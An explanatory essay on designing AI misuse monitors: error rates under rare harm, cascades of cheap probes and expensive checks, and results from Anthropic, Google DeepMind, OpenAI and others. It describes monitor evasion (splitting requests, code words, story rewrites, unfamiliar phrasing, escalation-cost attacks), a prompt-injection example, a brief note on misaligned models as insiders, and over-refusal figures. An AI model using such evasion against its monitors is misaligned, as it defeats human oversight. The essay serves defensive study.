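# Monitoring AI systems for ordinary and adversarial inputs at once

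## What the monitor must do and how to state it in numbers

Companies that offer large language models to the public often run a second system, usually called a monitor in AI safety, to catch misuse. A monitor reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and decides whether to let an exchange (a user's input and the model's response) proceed. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past that training. A monitor adds a layer of protection that the developer can adjust or replace without retraining the model.

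Almost all inputs to a public monitor are harmless, such as chemistry questions from students, code from programmers, and requests for recipes. A few are written deliberately to make the monitor misclassify them. The monitor must be cheap to run and rarely wrong on ordinary inputs, and it must also limit the damage from the deliberate attempts. Researchers have long studied each requirement, but combining the two is harder, partly because they call for different kinds of numbers.

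### What a monitor reads and what it can do

A monitor that reads only the input can stop a request before the model processes it, but attackers can get round it by splitting the request into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. Attackers can get round a monitor that reads only the output by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The paper's remedy is a monitor that reads the whole exchange, so that it assesses the answer in light of the question.

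Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe adds only the small cost of running it.

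Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Designers choose separately what the system does when the score is above the threshold. It can let the exchange through and log it for later study, escalate it to a slower or more expensive judge or to a human, fall back to a less capable model for the answer, or refuse. It can also refuse partway through an answer. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) rescores the text at every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the score is too high.

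A false alarm does much more harm with some of these responses than with others. A needless log entry takes up storage and a little of someone's privacy. A needless escalation uses computation or a reviewer's time, and a needless refusal leaves an honest user without an answer. An error rate that is tolerable for escalation can therefore be far too high for refusal.

### Who the adversary may be

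The obvious adversary is the user. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. They distinguish it from misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

An outsider without an account can also attack. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the model to carry out the attacker's task by placing an instruction in text the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for a visiting AI agent to forward its user's mail. The user is the victim in this case, so a monitor that suspends the user's account punishes the wrong person.

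The model is in principle the hardest adversary, because it produces the text and activations that the monitor reads. Shah and colleagues would treat a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, much as computer security treats a suspect employee. Most of the evidence from deployed monitors concerns users, and a growing number of tests cover injected text. Those two adversaries are the main subject here.

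### Counting errors when harm is rare

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can flag a benign exchange, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, scores both kinds of error because misses threaten safety and false positives can overwhelm the people who check them.

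Neither rate depends on how common harm is. Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that really are harmful, depends on it heavily. If a share π of all exchanges is harmful, the monitor's recall is r and its false positive rate is f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the argument to language models, assuming that 8% of queries are malicious. Out of 100 queries, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and wrongly flags about 9 of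 the 92 harmless ones. Its precision is 44%, so most of its flags are wrong.

The same benchmark tests monitors on the difficult task of predicting, from an AI agent's innocent-looking early steps, whether it will later act unethically. None of the models tested missed 25% or fewer of the bad cases while keeping precision at 70% or more. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the bad cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would be wrong at the 8% base rate.

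For the gravest kinds of misuse, 8% is presumably far too high. A service that handles 100 million exchanges a day would stop 380,000 of them at a flag rate of 0.38% and 50,000 at 0.05%. Anthropic has published figures of both sizes for its own monitors. Suppose that 100 of the day's exchanges are seriously harmful and that the monitor with the lower flag rate catches 95 of them. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is only about 0.2%, because only one in every 500 or so of its 50,000 flags is correct. If a person spent two minutes on each flag, reviewing a day's flags would occupy about 200 people full time. To raise precision to one half at the same recall, the monitor could make only 95 false positives a day, which is fewer than one per million benign exchanges.

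Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A monitor that never flags anything is right about 99.9999% of that day's exchanges, while the monitor that catches 95 of the 100 attacks is right about 99.95% of them and so scores lower. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares safety classifiers with and without a step of written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it cut the recall of one fine-tuned classifier from 40.0% to 13.8%. Since deployed classifiers often have to keep their false positive rate below 1%, a developer who went by accuracy would have picked the worse monitor.

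One way to state the requirement is as a weighted sum of the two error rates. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds this way, giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. When attacks are rare, this weighting still counts a single miss as far worse than a single false alarm. If 100 exchanges in 100 million are harmful, one percentage point of miss rate is one attack, while one percentage point of false positive rate is a million benign exchanges. At that base rate, one miss counts as much as 100,000 false alarms. Whether that ratio is right is a matter of judgement, but a deployer can hardly judge it before converting the rates into numbers of events.

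### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

The counts so far take the single exchange as the unit. Users live with a monitor for longer than that. The table below follows the same 100 million daily exchanges on the assumption that a session has ten exchanges, that an account makes twenty exchanges a day for 30 days, and that false flags fall independently. It gives the share and number of benign units that meet at least one flag. (The hundred harmful exchanges are too few to affect the figures.)

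| Unit | Flag rate 0.05% | Flag rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange (100 million a day) | 0.05%, or 50,000 | 0.38%, or 380,000 |
| A session of 10 exchanges (10 million a day) | 0.5%, or 50,000 | 3.7%, or 374,000 |
| An account over 30 days (5 million accounts) | 26%, or 1.3 million | 90%, or 4.5 million |

A monitor that errs once in 2,000 exchanges would wrongly flag a quarter of all customers at least once in a month. This estimate rests on the weak assumption that false flags are independent. In practice they cluster on people whose honest work resembles misuse, so fewer customers would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged many times. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary test prompts but 6.7% of benign cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. Someone who asked twenty such questions a day would get a false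 flag on three days out of four.

Published figures are also hard to compare when their units differ. The 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues is a rise in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues is a share of queries. If each conversation had ten exchanges, 0.38% of conversations would come to about 0.04% of exchanges. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is therefore little evidence of improvement until someone measures both systems in the same unit.

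Larger units, such as accounts, can help the defender. Shah and colleagues mention restricting users who often trigger monitors. Suppose the system acts only on an account's third flag in a month. At a flag rate of 0.05%, about 0.4% of the benign accounts in the table would reach three flags, while 26% would reach one. An attacker who tries twenty prompts, each with an even chance of a flag, would almost certainly reach three. But attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts, and a good enough jailbreak draws no flags.

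Harm also has its own unit, which here is a set of answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed and correct answers to most of a long list of questions. If an attacker had an independent 0.6 probability of getting a full answer to each of ten necessary questions, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' illustrative model also assumes independence, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets harmful answers to most target questions in a domain, breaks this assumption because it makes the monitor's misses correlated.

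Some attacks can be detected only when messages are examined together, because each message looks harmless alone. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks that build up over a sequence of messages, therefore defines a monitor's errors on whole histories. It uses worst-case error rates, so its bounds hold whatever strategy the attacker uses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead sets requirements for the missed-attack rate and the benign pass rate, both averaged over a fixed distribution of inputs. Its guarantees are therefore very different, even though the two papers use nearly the same words for their errors.

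### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each item is a separate random draw from one unchanging distribution. Benign traffic fits this description reasonably well, so an error rate measured on a large enough random sample of it will be about the same on tomorrow's benign traffic.

An attacker's inputs need not resemble the sample used to test the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful request in 10,000, measured on a random sample of harmful requests. Somebody who guesses blindly will need about 10,000 tries on average to find a request it misses, which is feasible with a script. Somebody who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer. The request may then keep working until the developer changes the monitor, and the attacker can share it with others. AISI makes the general point that safety arguments based on average-case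 behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the system into rare but unsafe states.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded cyberattack requests, but 42.5% when they had a language model rewrite each request as part of a story. This was a mild attack, since each request was rewritten only once and without feedback from the probe. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for injected text. Several defences that held up well against fixed attack templates let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could see the outcomes and revise.

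Theorists distinguish an oblivious adversary, which fixes all of its inputs in advance, from an adaptive adversary, which chooses each input after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. A list of old jailbreaks copied from a forum is oblivious, and a person who rewords a prompt after every refusal is adaptive. The adaptive adversary in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) also sees the past benign inputs, which most real attackers do not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that random data are a special case of the oblivious adversary, if the adversary is allowed to draw the whole sequence at random beforehand. Any guarantee against such an adversary therefore also covers random data, though it may be looser than necessary there.

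A monitor that treats all traffic as hostile refuses too much of it in practice. Sharma and colleagues report that an early Anthropic prototype, tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

The same problem arises in theory. Suppose harmfulness depends only on a score between 0 and 1, with everything above some unknown cutoff harmful, and the monitor learns the correct label after each decision. It can err only on scores in the gap between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. With random data, the t-th score lands in that gap with probability at most 2/t, because it would have to be the highest harmless or lowest harmful score so far, and each of the t scores is equally likely to come last. Adding up 2/t over a million rounds gives fewer than 30 expected errors. An adaptive adversary can present the midpoint of the gap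 every time and declare whichever label the monitor did not predict. Some cutoff always remains consistent with these labels, so a deterministic monitor errs on every round. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) use this class of cutoff rules to show how much the two settings differ, and they call the bounds for fully adversarial data very pessimistic and often vacuous in practice.

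### Regret

When a developer has to choose among several monitor settings over time, the usual measure is regret, which is the total loss incurred minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a developer moves among three thresholds during a month and has a total loss of 12,400, with false alarms and misses each given an agreed weight. Keeping the middle threshold throughout would have led to a loss of 11,900, and keeping either of the others would have led to a larger one, so the regret is 500. Theorists look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

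Low regret means only that the monitor does almost as well as the best of the three thresholds. If all three let a certain jailbreak through, regret on those exchanges is zero even though the attack succeeds every time. AISI adds that an average-case regret bound still allows single errors, which matters where one error could do great harm.

Adaptive adversaries also make regret harder to interpret. The best fixed choice in hindsight is judged on the inputs the attacker actually sent, but an attacker facing the middle threshold all month would have sent different prompts. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, calls the interpretation ambiguous in this case. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) instead proposes policy regret, which compares the actual loss with the loss the fixed choice would have incurred if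 the adversary had reacted to it.

### Three forms of a double guarantee

A promise about ordinary and hostile inputs at once can take at least three forms, and they protect a deployer against different things.

A best-of-both-worlds guarantee means that a single method has regret near the best possible for random data when all the data are random, and near the best possible for adversarial data when an adversary picks everything. The deployer doesn't have to guess in advance whether the traffic is hostile. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) gives such a method for bandit problems, where the learner picks one option per round and sees only the result of that option. In the standard theory, regret can grow like the logarithm of the number of rounds on random data and like the square root on adversarial data. Over a million rounds,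 ignoring constants, these are about 14 and 1,000. Real traffic is a mixture, however, and once it includes even a few hostile inputs, this form of the guarantee gives only the weaker bound.

Corruption-robust guarantees cover mixtures of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They assume the data is random but let an adversary alter the feedback by a total amount C, called the corruption level. The loss is roughly what it would have been on clean data, plus a term that grows with C. When C is zero, the monitor gets the full benefit of random data. Suppose a monitor adjusts itself using appeals from users, and an attacker files 500 false appeals. The deployer can expect damage in some proportion to those 500, without a sudden collapse. The guarantee weakens as C grows, and an attacker with a script can easily make C large.

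Goel and colleagues introduced a third form, for a learner that may abstain, or decline to predict a label. In a deployed monitor, abstaining would correspond to escalation, fallback or refusal. Blanchard and colleagues keep two counts for it: wrong predictions on all inputs, and abstentions on benign inputs only. Both should be small however many hostile inputs arrive. In the cutoff example, the monitor can abstain whenever a score falls in the gap, so it never makes a wrong prediction. Hostile inputs can only narrow the gap, so the monitor abstains fewer than 30 times on average over a million ordinary inputs. More complicated rules lead to more errors or abstentions.

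This form comes closest to what a deployer of a monitor wants, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how many hostile inputs arrive. That is possible because the theory doesn't penalize abstaining on a hostile input. In a real service, each escalation takes up a reviewer or an expensive model, so an attacker who sends a million strange prompts can overwhelm the reviewers without causing a single wrong prediction. A deployer using this form would have to set a separate limit on the reviewer time and money spent on escalations.

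## Building a cheap screen with an expensive second check

A deployer who ran an accurate judge on every exchange would spend nearly all the money on harmless ones. Engineers usually avoid this with a cascade, a sequence of classifiers that each pass only suspicious or uncertain cases to the next. Viola and Jones popularized the idea in 2001 with an object detector that discarded most of an image with a very fast test before slower tests examined the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI now use cascades to monitor their language models, and Google DeepMind has published detailed experiments with one.

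### How a cascade decides and what it costs

The simplest cascade has two parts: a cheap screen that scores everything and an expensive check that handles only some of it. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the screen and a prompted language model as the check. They compare the probe's score s with two thresholds:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the prompt goes through;
- if s ≥ τ₂, the system flags it;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the language model decides.

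The probe classifies the clear cases, whose scores fall outside the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and the language model classifies the doubtful ones in between. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues calculated the cost and error rate of many pairs on validation data. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which raises the cost.

Anthropic's cascades have a single escalation threshold. Exchanges that score below it go through and the rest go to the second check, so the screen never blocks anything by itself.

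The cost of either version follows from three numbers. If the screen costs c₁ per exchange, the check costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the check, then

cost per exchange = c₁ + e·c₂.

In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the screen uses about a third as much compute as the check and escalates about 10% of traffic. The system therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the check on everything. The screen accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the escalated share would reduce total compute by 12%, while halving the screen's compute would reduce it by 38%, so it made sense for Anthropic to look next for a screen that uses less compute.

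A screen can be much less precise than a system that refuses requests. Suppose it escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and 10% of benign ones to a second check, which flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the benign ones. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93% of harmful exchanges and wrongly refuses 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05% of benign ones.

With a single threshold, an attack succeeds if it gets past either part. With two thresholds, recall is the share of attacks that score above τ₂, plus the share that score between the thresholds times the check's recall on those attacks. The screen can then catch some attacks that the check would have missed, but the check no longer corrects the screen's most confident false alarms.

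### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, rather than a cascade. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to forbid and to allow. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from this list. On synthetic jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% for the unguarded model to 4.4%. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to serve the model rose by 23.7%.

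Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, to stop attacks that split or disguise harmful text. It assesses the prompt, then reassesses the whole exchange after each new batch of answer tokens. The system stores its computations on earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them. Because a larger model now reads the output, this design used 50% more compute than Anthropic's reimplementation of the 2025 system.

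The two-stage cascade then cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer version of the second-stage classifier, with a more efficient pipeline, gave a threefold reduction by itself. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 1/0.43, or 2.3. Either "a third" and "10%" were rounded down substantially, or escalation uses compute that the formula omits.

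In the system of January 2026, the screen is a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token t, the probe combines the activations ψ from all of the model's layers into one number, called a logit:

z_t = w·ψ_t + b.

The higher the logit, the higher the estimated probability of harm, with zero corresponding to one half.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe must score unfinished ones. If two exchanges have the same opening and only one later turns to making a weapon, ordinary training would push the estimated probability of harm in the opening towards one half, even though the opening is harmless.

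Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not flag an exchange. For example, fifteen logits of −2 and one of +20 average to about −0.6. They also weighted the training loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s),

where z̄ is the averaged logit and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position at −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a position at +3. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passage where the harm appears and mostly ignores the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm takes most of the weight and incurs a large penalty. That suits a monitor that works during the answer, since one alarm can cut off everything after it.

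Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to defeat the system). About 1.4% of the attacks got through. The probe did better than the small model that had served as the screen and nearly as well as the compute-intensive classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. Its great advantage is that it needs little compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers estimate that a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

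When the probe's score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, even if the answer is only half written. The final score combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Keeping the probe's logit in the final score helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate text classifiers. A strongly positive probe logit can also outweigh a mildly negative classifier logit. For example, +3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier combine to give +1.2.

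During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring production traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalation in 110 ended in a flag. The table compares Cunningham and colleagues' four systems, with the compute of the reimplemented 2025 design set to 100%.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
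|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost formula roughly accounts for the last compute figure. The newer Haiku classifier's compute would be about 50% on this scale if it read everything, and 5.5% of that is 2.75%. If the 2025 system's overhead of 23.7% also applied to the reimplementation, the new monitor would add about 0.8% to the compute needed to serve the model.

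The evidence on refusals is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Per 100 million exchanges, the final system refuses about 14,000 more than the two-stage cascade, while using an eighth of the compute. Even this comparison is loose, because according to the appendix the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, whereas the 0.05% comes from a month of shadow running. The systems also guarded different models. The final system held up best under red-teaming, so Anthropic's large savings in compute did not reduce robustness, but it is unclear how much honest users gained.

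### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests, which can look very much like a defender's requests or even ordinary programming. They applied the probes only to the user's input, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe gives every token a score, then combines the scores using a set rule. The choice of rule mattered most on long prompts, which in these tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained an attack before, after or among large bodies of code.

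The simplest rule is to average the token scores. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the mean is still about −1, and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe takes a weighted mean, with weights that it learns from the activations, but this can dilute the signal too. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, instead takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored high by accident, a benign prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. The probe that the researchers selected for further work computes a weighted mean over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those means.

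Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the two that Kramár and colleagues examined both used rules similar to MultiMax.

The table shows how these designs did on long prompts and gives their weighted error across all the tests. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

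| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
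| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

Kramár and colleagues trained all the probes in the table on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well lowered its error to 2.38%, but took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted into the accelerators' memory. A better rule for combining scores achieved nearly the same error with far fewer resources.

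In the researchers' results, Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than every probe, which contradicts their claim that one probe outperformed all of the language models. The probes came close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and they clearly beat Flash-Lite.

When Kramár and colleagues deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and trusted the probe on the rest, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. They also describe a cascade that beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. That must be a different setting, because with a nearly free probe, deferring 8% of prompts costs about one twelfth as much as using Flash for all of them. Past a certain point, deferring more prompts increased the error, probably because Flash sometimes overturned correct verdicts on cases that were easy for the probe. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving in cost is much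 better established than the gain in accuracy.

### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor for a model released in September 2026. The first tier picks out messages related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety policy, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category.

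Several topic classifiers run side by side, some of them on activations, and a flag from any one escalates the message, which improves recall. If two classifiers each missed 10% of relevant messages independently, only 1% would get past both. Real classifiers miss some of the same messages, so the benefit would be smaller.

A topic filter has to escalate a chemistry student's question along with a poisoner's, so the share of traffic it escalates depends on the work a service's customers do. A service for programmers would probably send a lot of harmless code to the reasoner. But to evade the filter, an attacker has to hide the subject of a request, which is harder than hiding the intent behind it.

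For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has a further safeguard that runs while the model is answering. It first deployed this for Sol and Terra, two models in the family introduced in July by the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When classifiers on the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. If the check finds no harm, the text resumes. OpenAI trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

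With this arrangement, a false alarm may delay an honest user by only a few moments, although longer interruptions do happen. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running agent work and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

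An outside test suggests that OpenAI has accepted more false alarms in return for more protection. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent harmful and benign biology requests to Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. The test also counts answers that avoid the question, so it measures the model and the monitor together. Its benign requests are all about biology, so the rate of wrongful refusals is weak evidence about refusals on general traffic.

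### Attacks that never reach the check

The second check can only catch attacks that the screen escalates. If the screen escalates 90% of attacks, the cascade's recall can't exceed 90%, even with a perfect check. With two thresholds, the limit is the share of attacks that score above τ₁. Lowering τ₁ raises this limit but also sends more benign exchanges to the check.

Developers can only set the threshold using attacks they know about. Cunningham and colleagues set the screen in the two-stage system to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. The screen's recall on a new kind of attack could be much lower, and the second check wouldn't reveal this because it only receives exchanges that the screen flags.

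Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how badly this can go in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* Their cascade, GuardChain, begins with a list of forbidden text patterns. Next, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor scores a prompt by its words and phrases. Prompts that score within 0.15 of the 0.5 midpoint go to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor. The researchers trained the word-based classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested the cascade on five others.

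The word-based classifier gives almost no weight to words that were missing from its training data, so it labeled attacks in unfamiliar language "harmless" with high confidence. This happened with 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%), and none of those reached the neural network.

Majhi and colleagues score their systems by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Adding the neural network raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Nearly all of the test prompts were attacks, so precision was close to 1, and these scores correspond to a recall of about 28% and 40%. The cascade therefore still missed about three attacks in five. Widening the band of scores that trigger escalation helps somewhat, since a narrower band of 0.05 gave an F1 of only 0.478. But no band around the midpoint can catch an error that the first check makes with near certainty. A detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs,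 whatever their score, would address this problem more directly.

The neural network alone had an F1 of 0.981, but this is weak evidence against the cascade because the test contained only 100 benign prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. The network's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 benign prompts. A service that sent it every unfamiliar prompt would catch nearly all of the attacks but refuse many honest users.

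Even on familiar data, a cascade can be worse than one of its parts. The word-based classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968 on jailbreaks from the same collections as its training data. Putting the list of text patterns in front of it reduced this to 0.909, and adding the neural network raised it only to 0.911. The pattern list made final decisions on 18% of the prompts, some of them evidently wrong, and those prompts never reached the later stages.

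The screen is not always weaker than the second check, either. When Majhi and colleagues garbled prompts with misspellings and invisible characters, the word-based classifier kept an F1 of 0.948, while Gemma-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned for the same job, fell to 0.687. In a cascade with Gemma as the second check, escalating a garbled prompt could have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

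### Attacks on the bill

The cost formula also implies that an attacker could make a monitor expensive to run by sending harmless text that looks alarming, which raises the escalated share e. In Anthropic's two-stage system, raising e from 10% to 20% would increase the monitor's cost by 23%. With a nearly free probe, doubling e roughly doubles the cost. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, 5.5% escalation means 5.5 million checks a day. To double that, an attacker would need to send another 5.5 million exchanges a day that all set off the probe.

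However, the cost per exchange can't exceed c₁ + c₂, and this limit may be tolerable when the second check is a small model. Based on Anthropic's relative figures and the 2025 overhead, running the Haiku classifier on all traffic would add about 12% to the cost of serving the model. The limit is far higher if a person does the check. At two minutes each, reviewing 5.5 million extra cases a day would take about 23,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

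Faster hardware could reduce the minimum time an automated check takes. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a specialised chip could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. Their company has not yet manufactured the chip.

Published costs need the same scrutiny as error rates. Majhi and colleagues report that their cascade costs $3.58 per million unfamiliar prompts, against $6.80 for the neural network alone. Their figure counts only the cost of whichever classifier made the final decision on each prompt. But every prompt goes through the word-based classifier first, at $2.77 per million, and 20.3% then go on to the neural network, so the full cost is 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80, or $4.15 per million. This reduces the saving from the reported factor of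 1.9 to 1.6.

### What theory says about cascades of robust classifiers

The examples so far don't show whether a cascade would be safe if each of its parts were provably robust. A classifier is robust at an input if it gives the same verdict for every input within a set distance ε of it, and for some image classifiers a program can certify this. It seems natural to build a cascade from such classifiers by taking the first verdict that the program can certify.

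Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that this cascade need not be robust, even where it has issued a certificate. A small example on a number line shows why. Let ε be 1, and let classifier A call everything below 1 harmless and everything else harmful, while classifier B calls everything harmful. At the point 0.5, A can't certify its verdict, because its boundary is less than 1 away. B can, so the cascade certifies "harmful". But an attacker can move the input to −0.2, a distance of 0.7. A's boundary is now more than 1 away, so A certifies "harmless" and the cascade returns that verdict without using B. Both certificates are valid for the classifiers that issued them, but the attacker has changed which classifier decides. In one of the paper's experiments, a cascade classified 97% of test images correctly and certified those verdicts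 as robust, but an attack reduced its accuracy to 11%.

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*. They start with a method that produces classifiers that are accurate on ordinary data but robust on only a small share β of it. They train one classifier, then train each new one on the data where none of the earlier ones is robust. If each is robust on a share β of what remains, a share (1 − β)^k is left after k rounds. With β at 10%, 44 rounds leave less than 1%. At prediction time, the cascade uses the first classifier whose verdict is constant throughout the neighbourhood of the input.

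The two results are compatible because Blum and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They require robustness over a larger neighbourhood, twice the radius when distance is measured in the usual way, so that a classifier can still certify its verdict after the attacker moves the input. They also require each classifier to be accurate on unaltered inputs. In the number-line example, A and B disagree at 0.5 before any attack, so one of them must be wrong there. If A were right at 0.5, it could not certify a wrong verdict at −0.2, because the neighbourhood it has to check includes 0.5.

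Certificates of this kind cover small, exactly defined changes, such as slightly altered pixels, and rewriting a request as a story is a much bigger change. The accuracy condition is still relevant to text, and it can fail even before an attacker alters a prompt. In Majhi and colleagues' test, the word-based classifier was confidently wrong about most of the unfamiliar attacks, which were taken unaltered from public collections.

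## Detecting inputs unlike those seen before

The word-based classifier in Majhi and colleagues' cascade let most unfamiliar attacks through because it scored prompts only for harm. A monitor can estimate harm with a guard model, which is a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. It can also use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to estimate how far an exchange differs from the monitor's training data.

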